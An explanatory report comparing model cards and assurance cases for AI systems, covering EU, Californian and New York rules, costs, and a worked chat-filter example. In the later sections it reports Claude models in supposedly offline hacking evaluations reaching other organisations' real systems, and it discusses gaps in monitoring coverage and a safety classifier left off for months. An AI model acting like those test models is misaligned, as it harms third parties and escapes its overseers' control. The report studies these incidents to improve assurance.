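
METR has also written a risk assessment itself instead of reviewing a company's. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. The confirmation bias that worries Leveson is less of a problem here, because METR had no product to defend. But METR still needed each company's permission to see the models, so a company that expected a bad result could have declined to take part.

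## Choosing a document for regulators, buyers and users

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports with the company's help and sometimes with private data. Most people who rely on an AI system have only the published documents. Their questions are also narrower, such as which of two filters to buy or whether a hospital may use a particular tool. The document they need depends on the decision.

### Developers choosing a model

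A developer looking for a model to build on may have dozens of candidates and time to test only a few. Model cards help here because they are short and often share headings. The developer can drop any model whose licence or language is wrong, or whose card lists the planned use as unsuitable, and then compare the results listed for the rest. An assurance case is of little help at this stage because it concerns a system in a stated setting, and the developer hasn't built the system yet.

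Buyers still need to know how well each model will work in the new product. Suppose a games company is comparing two message filters. One caught 94% of abuse on a public forum, and the other caught 91% in another game's chat. The second may suit the company better despite its lower score, because its test was more like the real task. The company could run both filters on 500 abusive messages from its own players. If the scores matched those on the model cards, each would have a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the 3-point gap could still be due to chance.

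There is little evidence on whether cards improve such choices, since Liang and colleagues' experiment measured only downloads.

### Buyers comparing suppliers

A company that buys a finished product needs a system card more than a model card, because the safeguards, human moderators and appeals process all affect how well the product works. If a failure could seriously hurt someone, the buyer also needs an assurance case for its own setting.

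The buyer should read the card together with the contract. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are less well placed to spot risks. The card's list of unsuitable uses can therefore help the supplier avoid liability for misuse, as well as helping the buyer avoid misusing the system.

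A buyer can ask the supplier four questions that a card often leaves open:

- Which version did you test, and is it the one we will get?
- Will you tell us before you change it?
- May we run our own tests before we pay?
- Will you put the error rates in the contract?

None of the studies of published cards described earlier followed a buyer through a purchase, so they don't show how often a card changes which supplier wins.

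### Regulators deciding whether to permit a use

A regulator has to approve or refuse, so an assurance case is the better starting point. The company has to supply the argument, and under the default that Buhl and colleagues propose, the regulator refuses if the argument is unconvincing.

That default works only if the regulator has the power to refuse and the time to read. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework on both points. Under the proposal, CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI models, would have to evaluate certain models before release but couldn't block them. A company could also release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If companies submitted fifteen models in a period when CAISI could finish only ten evaluations, five could be released without a finished evaluation.

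The best evidence about how regulators use assurance cases still comes from older industries such as offshore oil, and it is hard to interpret.

### Auditors

An auditor checks whether what a company wrote is true. An assurance case and the records behind it are the most useful material for this, because the case shows which records matter. To check the claim that the filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 threats, an auditor could confirm that the 3,000 test threats came from the game's chat, rerun a sample of them, and compare the version tested with the version in use. A card might list the same test result among fifty others without showing which ones the company relies on.

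The records may be hard to collect. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) found that individual teams mostly produced security evidence themselves, without a common system for the whole organisation, and that the difficulties in handling it were mainly organisational rather than technical. An auditor may therefore find that nobody can locate the log of a sound test.

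Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The value of the audits will depend on whether the auditors judge a company's safety policy or only its compliance with that policy. Readers should also look for the information Staufer and colleagues want in an audit card, such as who chose and paid the auditor.

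### People affected by a system

A player whose messages keep disappearing, or a job applicant rejected by a CV filter, doesn't get to choose the system. They need to know that an AI system was involved, why it produced its result and how to challenge that result. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use model cards to seek a remedy, but a card can't help someone who doesn't know the system exists.

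The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. It heard about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates their work, so some people will be harmed and have no redress.

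A short notice at the point of use would help these people more than a 200-page system card. It should name the system and the organisation responsible, and explain how to get a human decision. Results by group become useful once someone complains. A player who writes in the second dialect could point to the filter's much higher rate of wrongly blocked messages in that dialect. But a group's error rate can't show that the filter wrongly blocked a particular message, so the player also needs the record of that decision.

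### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York require some documents, but most of these are closer to model cards than to assurance cases.

| Rule | What the company writes | Who sees it | Who can reject it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation for high-risk systems | Mostly description, with some reasons | National authorities and notified bodies | Notified bodies, for some systems; authorities can also act after a sale | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
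| EU code of practice, Model Documentation Form | Description | EU and national authorities on request; companies building on the model get parts of it | Nobody in advance | Rules on these models since 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security Model Report | Description and argument | The European Commission's AI Office | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Rules on these models since 2 August 2025 |
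| California's SB 53 | Description, with summaries of risk assessments | The public | Nobody, but the attorney general can sue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and a state office | Nobody, but the attorney general can sue | 1 January 2027 |

#### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates a system according to its use. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and assisting in robotic surgery among its examples of high-risk uses. A filter for game chat isn't among them, but if an employer used the filter's model to monitor staff, the system would probably count as high-risk.

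The European Commission's copy of *Article 11*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to write technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must "demonstrate" that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that check products) enough information to judge whether it does.

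The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, asks mainly for descriptions, although the requirement to "demonstrate" compliance suggests an assurance case. The provider must describe the system's purpose and version, its hardware, its training data, its cybersecurity measures and its accuracy for particular groups of people. Test reports must be dated and signed by whoever is responsible, which will help auditors. A few entries require the provider to give reasons for its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, describe any trade-offs, and explain why its performance measures suit the system.

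No entry requires the provider to connect each result to the requirement it supports, so a provider could supply every item and leave the authority to work out whether the system complies. An entry on standards comes closest to an argument. A provider that follows an official EU standard can list it, and the law then presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. Without such a standard, the provider must describe in detail how it met them.

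For now, providers have almost no harmonised standards to list. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. A provider preparing its documentation today would therefore have to explain most of its solutions itself. A team that already had an assurance case could copy much of the explanation from it.

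Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would have applied. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

The omnibus also allows small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, to give the same elements in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The simplified form supports part of this complaint, because a company saves some time by writing less about a test but still has to run it.

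#### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard does.

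The code contains a Model Documentation Form, which resembles a model card. The company fills in facts such as the model's size, release date, training data and energy use. It keeps the form ready for the authorities and gives selected parts to companies that build products on the model. It doesn't have to publish the form, so people affected by the model may never see it.

The Safety and Security Model Report is for the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company must send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model and its tests. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

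This comes closest to an assurance case of the five documents in the table. A company has to state a conclusion and the defeaters that would overturn it, so the AI Office can review the argument as METR reviewed Anthropic's. The main difference from the offshore oil regime is that the company doesn't need the AI Office to accept the report before releasing the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, but the model may already be in use when it acts.

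#### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first US state law designed for potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and also covers incident reports and whistleblower protections. The framework explains how the company plans to find and reduce catastrophic risks. The transparency report is similar to a short system card, and the largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

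Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as requiring disclosure rather than limiting what models can do. A company must follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets its own thresholds and doesn't have to prove to anyone that the remaining risk is acceptable. The attorney general can sue a company that skips a test it promised to run before each release, but may have no grounds to sue if the company never promised the test.

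A regulator also has to find out that the company skipped the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way of checking compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the two laws, an Illinois bill and others as signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. But neither state requires a company to have a regulator accept its framework before releasing a model.

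### Carnegie's advice on SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by thirteen authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. The paper presents the law as an answer to a dilemma. Rules written too early may lock in the wrong policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government uses what it learns to write better rules later.

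In practice, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others largely agrees with Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its view that government bodies can verify what the companies disclose seems to contradict the group, but it also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, and that officials must receive enough information about serious incidents. The two disagree mainly about whether a law with these gaps is a good first step.

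One of the open choices is how detailed a framework has to be. A commitment like "We test our models for dangerous capabilities" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept it. A framework that names the tests, the limits and who decides what happens when a model exceeds them can be wrong, but an outsider can check it. But detailed tests become outdated quickly, so the company will have to revise the framework more often.

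The report discloses that one of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. It also discloses that another writer has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the skills to write or check such frameworks, though they don't make the advice wrong.

### Industries that already expect a case

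Carmakers and medical device companies have more experience with assurance cases than AI companies. Mohamad notes that ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a safety case. A newer standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires a similar case for security against hackers.

Working with two large vehicle manufacturers, Mohamad identified 13 ways staff could use a security case, spanning many jobs and the whole life of a vehicle. At a large medical device company, there were 17 uses, some for regulators and some internal. This suggests that a case can be useful to the people who write it as well as to the authority that reads it. However, these are uses that staff and researchers identified, and they don't show whether the cars or devices became more secure.

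The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages makers of medical devices to use assurance cases when they seek approval, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024). The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate, recommends an assurance case. An FDA reviewer who finds the argument weak can ask for more evidence or keep the pump off the market. SB 53 does not give any official a comparable power over an AI model.

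For self-driving vehicles, the main standard built around a safety case is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It contains long lists of hazards and mistakes for people writing a safety case to consider, such as unusual pedestrians or a sensor that fails without warning. They can leave a topic out only if they explain why it doesn't apply. UL 4600 doesn't set an accident rate that counts as safe enough, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

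ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is the general standard for assurance cases about systems and software. Its second part lists what a case must contain, including claims, arguments, evidence, justifications and assumptions. An author can use Goal Structuring Notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation or plain text. The standard sets requirements for the structure of a case, but not for the quality of its contents. The first Nimrod case could have met these requirements with all its factual errors, so a certificate of conformity gives no assurance about the system itself.

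| | Is a case expected? | Who decides whether it is good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil and gas in Britain | Yes, by law | The regulator, before work starts |
| Medical devices in the US | Encouraged, and recommended for infusion pumps | The FDA, before the device goes on sale |
| Road vehicles under ISO 26262 | Yes, by the standard | The manufacturer and its assessors |
| Self-driving vehicles under UL 4600 | Yes, where a company adopts the standard | The company and an independent assessor |
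| Advanced AI models in the EU | A justification of the risk, for companies following the code | The company, with the AI Office able to act later |

### British MPs on missing thresholds and powers

Britain helped to invent the safety case but has no equivalent law for advanced AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which a committee of the House of Commons published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Three of them directly concern the documents described here:

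- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- There is no independent check of companies' safety claims.
- Companies don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.

The first gap affects the other two because, if the government required safety evidence without setting a limit, each company would choose its own limit, and an independent checker could confirm only that the company had met it. The MPs think that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

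The AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced models, can't fill the gaps by itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises its work but notes that it isn't a regulator. The institute depends on companies' cooperation for access to models before release, and can't make a company act when it disagrees with the company's own safety assessment. The committee also lists the lack of power to restrict or halt a model as a gap. No British official can refuse a safety case for an AI model the way a regulator can for an oil platform.

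The government doesn't have to adopt these conclusions, which come from a parliamentary committee, but it has started to respond. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that the prime minister set out new principles for AI safety on 30 November. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, thinks the principles include many of the report's ideas. Principles alone would not give the institute the right to see a model or stop its release.

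### What the documents cost

A card can be quick to write. The cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took about 40 minutes each, not counting the tests, which the developers had already done. Odu and colleagues cite estimates that drafting and revising an assurance case can take several months. Even with a good template, an author has to find the right facts about the system and put them in the right places, which requires knowing both the system and the method.

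Odu and colleagues tried to reduce this work by having GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill in templates. The models followed the templates but misunderstood some relationships between the parts of a case, and they did worse than human experts. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so drafting probably takes much less work now. People still have to decide how many missed threats are acceptable and find out whether the moderators really answer within ten minutes.

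A short model card is usually enough when mistakes do little harm, people notice them quickly and someone can undo them, as with the smile detector that picks fun moments from a set of photographs. An assurance case is more likely to be worth the effort when a failure could kill someone, when the harm would be irreversible, or when several organisations each control part of the system and might assume that another has dealt with a danger.

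A rough calculation helps with the examples in between. The expected saving from a case is

saving = chance of a serious flaw × share of such flaws that the case and its review would find × cost avoided by finding one before release

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the message filter has a serious flaw, which would cost £300,000 after launch but £30,000 to fix beforehand. If writing and reviewing a case would reveal half of such flaws, the expected saving is

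0.1 × 0.5 × £270,000 = £13,500

A full case costing £40,000 would not be worth it. The company could instead spend a day writing down its main claim, the evidence, the warrant and the biggest remaining doubt.

Now suppose that the product is an infusion pump. A flaw would cost £10 million after launch, counting the harm to patients, and £100,000 to fix beforehand. With the same probabilities, the expected saving is

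0.1 × 0.5 × £9.9 million = £495,000

This would justify a case costing £200,000. All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on whose costs the company counts. If it counted only its own legal bills and not the harm to patients, it could easily conclude that the pump didn't need a case either.

### When nobody competent reads the document

An assurance case saves much less when people treat it as form-filling. If the writers of the pump's case copy a template and the reviewer skims it, they might find only 5% of serious flaws. The expected saving then falls to £49,500, and the company has wasted most of its £200,000. To break even, the writers and reviewer must find about 20% of the flaws.

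A signed document could be worse than a waste of money, because people may take fewer precautions once they have it. Leveson's objection to safety cases and the unread reports in the Nimrod project both point to this danger. A buyer may likewise feel safer because a supplier has published a 200-page card, even if nobody at the buyer's company has read the results that matter.

Requiring more documents does little good unless someone pays people to review them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the British government can't manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. A regulator with five good reviewers might achieve more by demanding full assurance cases for the ten most dangerous systems than by collecting model cards for ten thousand.

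A regulator or company can also test its reviewers by planting, say, ten serious errors in an old case, such as a test report for the wrong version, and counting how many they find. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so a good score proves little. But if the reviewers find only one of the ten, the organisation should train or replace them before it asks anyone to write another case.

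## What both documents can miss, and how they go out of date

Even a good reviewer mostly checks what the author chose to write about. A games company could make a sound argument that its chat filter catches 999 in every 1,000 threats, yet never mention the moderators who lost their jobs when the company introduced it or the false rumours that players spread in the same chat.

### Harms outside the scope

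Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limits the company's risk reports to catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Even an accurate risk report therefore leaves out concerns such as misinformation and effects on jobs.

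A harm can affect a report's assessment of other risks even when the report doesn't assess that harm separately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report from a security specialist's point of view, notes that cyberattacks have no chapter, rating or threshold of their own, so readers can't look up how likely Anthropic thinks a disastrous cyberattack is. Yet cybersecurity influenced more of the changes in the report than anything else, including the higher rating for misalignment and a plan to keep customers' data for longer.

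Definitions can narrow the scope further. Mowshowitz points out that the section on misalignment covers models that do harm on purpose and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. It would therefore leave out a model that accidentally corrupted its successor's training, even though the damage could be as great as if the model had done it deliberately.

Separate lists also make it harder to see how harms combine. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, objected that draft US guidance on the misuse of AI models excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, although each was likely to matter for managing misuse. For example, suppose the games company suspends players whose messages its filter often blocks. Bullies could then get people who write in the second dialect suspended by drawing them into long arguments, and an analysis of misuse that set bias aside would miss this risk.

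Authors can't cover every harm, but they can list the ones they leave out, explain why they left each one out, and name whoever is dealing with it. Anthropic's policy requires part of this, because each risk report has to include the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic may redact a risk report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons. It promises to mark every redaction in the public version and aims to explain each one briefly. An outsider with the full text can check whether it has done so, as METR (2025) did for the pilot report. METR found that the public version accurately showed where text was missing.

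Some of this secrecy is sensible. In August Anthropic withheld the details of weaknesses in its internal monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. Similarly, if the games company published its 3,000 test threats, players could study them to learn which wordings the filter catches.

Other redactions make the remaining text hard to use. The August report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights, the files that make up a trained model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. If all ten were equally likely to have a caveat, a reader who relied on any two would have a chance of only

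4/10 × 3/9 ≈ 0.13

or 13%, that neither had one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also redacted one incident completely. Claude, reviewing the draft for the company, thought that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version.

Outside review would help, but Anthropic's policy requires a full review only if a report meets two conditions. It must cover a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and its public version must be so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also demand a full review. It had not done so for the August report when Anthropic published it, although METR later reviewed two sections.

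Private test sets raise a similar problem, because outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good. The filter's developers could let an auditor read and rerun a random sample. Before testing, they could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single message. An auditor who later received the file could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had swapped the tests after seeing the results, though this wouldn't show whether the tests resembled real threats.

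### Who helps to set the claims

Players know things about threats that developers don't. For example, they might fear "I'll kill you" less than a stranger posting their home address. If the people labelling the test messages didn't count posting an address as a threat, the filter could pass all 3,000 tests and still let addresses through. The company should ask players while it is defining its terms, the second of Kelly's six steps. If it asks after the tests, it may have to relabel the messages and start again.

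In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) identify limited involvement of this kind as a gap in work on fair AI. They propose that a team drawn from several professions and interest groups agree on the goals and claims before development begins. Software then collects evidence for those claims from model cards, data cards and automated tests. They demonstrated the method on an illustrative example in finance, so it is not yet clear whether a bank would let its customers change the claims, or how much the customers would change them.

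Larger consultations have covered people's priorities rather than the claims made about a particular system. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project spent two weeks asking 1,000 people which risks from AI mattered most to them. OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results, but it kept the right to decide what to change.

### Tests that were not offline

An author can choose the right harms, publish the evidence and consult everyone affected, and still be wrong about a basic fact. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in environments that are supposed to be closed. In some of these tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the error. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to other organisations'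 real systems.

Anthropic began looking for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed one involving OpenAI's models on 21 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed Anthropic on whether it could confirm that there were no others. Anthropic found one more, from January, through the records it gathered for METR.

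Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that the total is four, but it relies on Claude's review, and Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed one of the known incidents. An independent investigation by METR, which Anthropic has agreed to, is therefore a useful check. The total excludes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts as well.

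Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor way to find the problem. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so reading 1,000 runs at random would have given about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before each run would have taken seconds. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

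A card that wrongly described such tests as offline would pass a check for missing sections, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the description. In an assurance case, "the test machines are offline" would be an assumption, but labelling it as one would help only if someone then tested it. The error could also affect the results, since a model with internet access might find help online, and its score would then no longer measure what it could do alone.

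Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models had described their surroundings as a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and reckless, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Anyone who had cited the July explanation in a safety case would have had to revise that part of the argument.

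### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's argument about biological weapons depends partly on classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges with its models. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms to talk to models or rate their answers, generating around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, often without checks that could stop even a low-skilled attacker.

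The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Staff who looked for warnings would have found none whether or not anyone had asked a dangerous question, so the lack of warnings was not evidence of safety.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

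The February risk report left out the feedback platforms, a route by which people could reach the models. Anthropic now thinks the risk at that time was "low", not "very low" as published. The filter's case has the same weak point, since it depends on threats having no other route to players, such as usernames. Each day, the games company could test every route by sending a harmless message that the filter should block, then checking that the filter blocks and records it.

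Vague wording can hide similar gaps. A company may truthfully claim to monitor its staff's use of AI while checking very little of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists coverage ranging from all of one kind of internal traffic to 0.02% of another. The incidents behind the higher misalignment rating occurred in a category where Anthropic sampled 0.2% of the traffic. A claim about monitoring should therefore include the share checked for each kind of use.

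### What should trigger a revision

Both documents need a version number, a date and the exact version of every part of the system. They also need a coverage date, after which the author doesn't promise to have included everything. The coverage date of Anthropic's August report, for example, falls before the company discovered the test incidents. Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days between the coverage date and publication.

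Readers also need a description of each change. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, appeared on 7 April and had a list of corrections three days later. One correction added page numbers. Another clarified that testers had attacked only one key part of the monitoring system, which weakens any claim that relied on that test.

Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis between risk reports when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed publicly. It also requires one within 30 days of the company deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. Both triggers concern new models, so neither would apply if the company discovered that a safeguard on an existing model had been off for months. It has to report changes like that, but it can generally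 wait for the next risk report. The classifier gap ended in April and appeared in the August report.

The games company could revise its documents whenever

- the developers change the filter, its settings or the software around it
- the company uses the filter somewhere new, such as in voice chat
- a safeguard fails, or someone finds that it wasn't running
- a measurement passes a limit
- six months go by without any of these

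### Linking claims to live measurements

In a "dynamic" safety case, the author attaches a measurement to a claim and sets a limit in advance. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false or at least in doubt. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as a rise in a model's low-confidence decisions, give earlier warning.

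Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, add a calculation that updates confidence in the claim. From r successes and s failures, they calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

One example is a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief is 0.956, disbelief is 0.043 and uncertainty is 0.001. While the model is running, a monitor checks whether the share of nearby cones it misses exceeds a set limit. Belief increases slowly while the model stays within the limit, and some of it moves to disbelief as soon as the model exceeds it.

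The penalty is immediate because a long good record can hide a new problem. After 3,000 caught threats, the filter's belief score would be 0.9993. If the company only added two misses to the count, the score would fall to just 0.9987, even though one miss is enough to undermine the claim of 1 in 1,000.

However, the starting score can be the same whether the test results support the claim or contradict it. The cone detector's results would be very strong evidence that it was good enough if it had to find 90% of cones, and very strong evidence that it wasn't if it had to find 99%, but the formula gives a belief of 0.956 in both cases. The method also requires knowing when the model is wrong. Herd and colleagues ran theirs in a simulator, which records where every cone is, whereas the games company learns that the filter missed a threat only when a person reads the message.

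*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reviews SafeML, a technique that looks for changes in the incoming data instead. For example, the software could plot the share of messages at or below each length, with one curve for the old data and one for the new. The further apart the curves are, the more performance may have suffered. Someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and a gap can't show whether a new phrase is a threat or a joke.

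### The filter meets a new slang term

Suppose players start writing "you're getting unplugged" as a threat of violence. The words are ordinary, and other players use them about routers and consoles. Soon the phrase accounts for 2% of threats, or 4,000 a year, and the filter misses 90% of these. Even if it catches everything else, its miss rate is now

0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

That is 18 in every 1,000, or 3,600 missed threats a year, when the claim allows 1 in 1,000.

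Moderators could notice this by checking a random sample of 100 threats each week and counting how many the filter missed. The company has to choose how many misses should raise an alarm.

| Rule | Weekly chance of an alarm at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 | Weekly chance after the slang spreads |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss | 9.5% | 84% |
| At least two misses | 0.5% | 54% |

The first rule would raise about five false alarms a year. The second would raise one about every four years and still have a 90% chance of detecting the slang within three weeks. Collecting a random sample of 100 threats means reading many messages, though, because threats are rare and the messages players report aren't a random sample.

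The filter itself hasn't changed, so a company that revised its documents only after software updates would leave them as they are. The table shows what needs attention.

| Document | Entry or claim | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Model details | Give the card a new version number and date, but keep the filter's |
| Card | Factors | Add new slang as something that affects performance |
| Card | Evaluation data | State when the testers collected the messages and that none contains the phrase |
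| Card | Results | Keep the old scores and add a separate one for the phrase |
| Card | Caveats | Warn that the filter misses most threats that use the phrase |
| Case | The test threats resemble real ones | Withdraw the claim |
| Case | The filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 threats | Withdraw the claim until the filter passes a new test |
| Case | Moderators deal quickly with the rest | Check whether they can cope with 3,600 missed threats a year instead of 200 |
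| Case | The filter missed none of 3,000 test threats | Keep the claim, but note that it concerns older threats |

The games company maintains the case, but the developers maintain the card and only they can warn their other customers, so the company has to tell them about the phrase.

If the developers retrain the filter, the old results no longer describe it. They need to repeat the whole test, check both dialects again, and add harmless messages about unplugging things, because the new version may block those too. If 2% of 3,000 new test threats contain the phrase, that is only 60 messages. Even if the filter catches all 60, it could still miss about 5% of threats containing the phrase, or almost 200 a year, so the developers should test many more examples of it.

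### Trials of continuous assurance

Several teams have connected monitoring to a safety argument, mostly for systems with a narrow purpose. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, a car system that pairs a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation with a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers have linked the software that runs models to certification, so that a change in operating conditions can lead to new evidence being gathered and another safety evaluation.

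The ACR Assess-AI programme, for example, supports the monitoring of medical imaging AI in everyday use at several healthcare facilities. If performance falls or results disagree, clinical administrators can review the cases and use what they learn to improve the monitoring. This keeps the evidence up to date more than it maintains a full assurance case, because people still have to work out which claims the new results affect.

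Such links were rare in the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed. Anthropic publicly revises its argument about general-purpose models in its risk reports, but these come months apart, and the games company would need to respond to a new threat within days.
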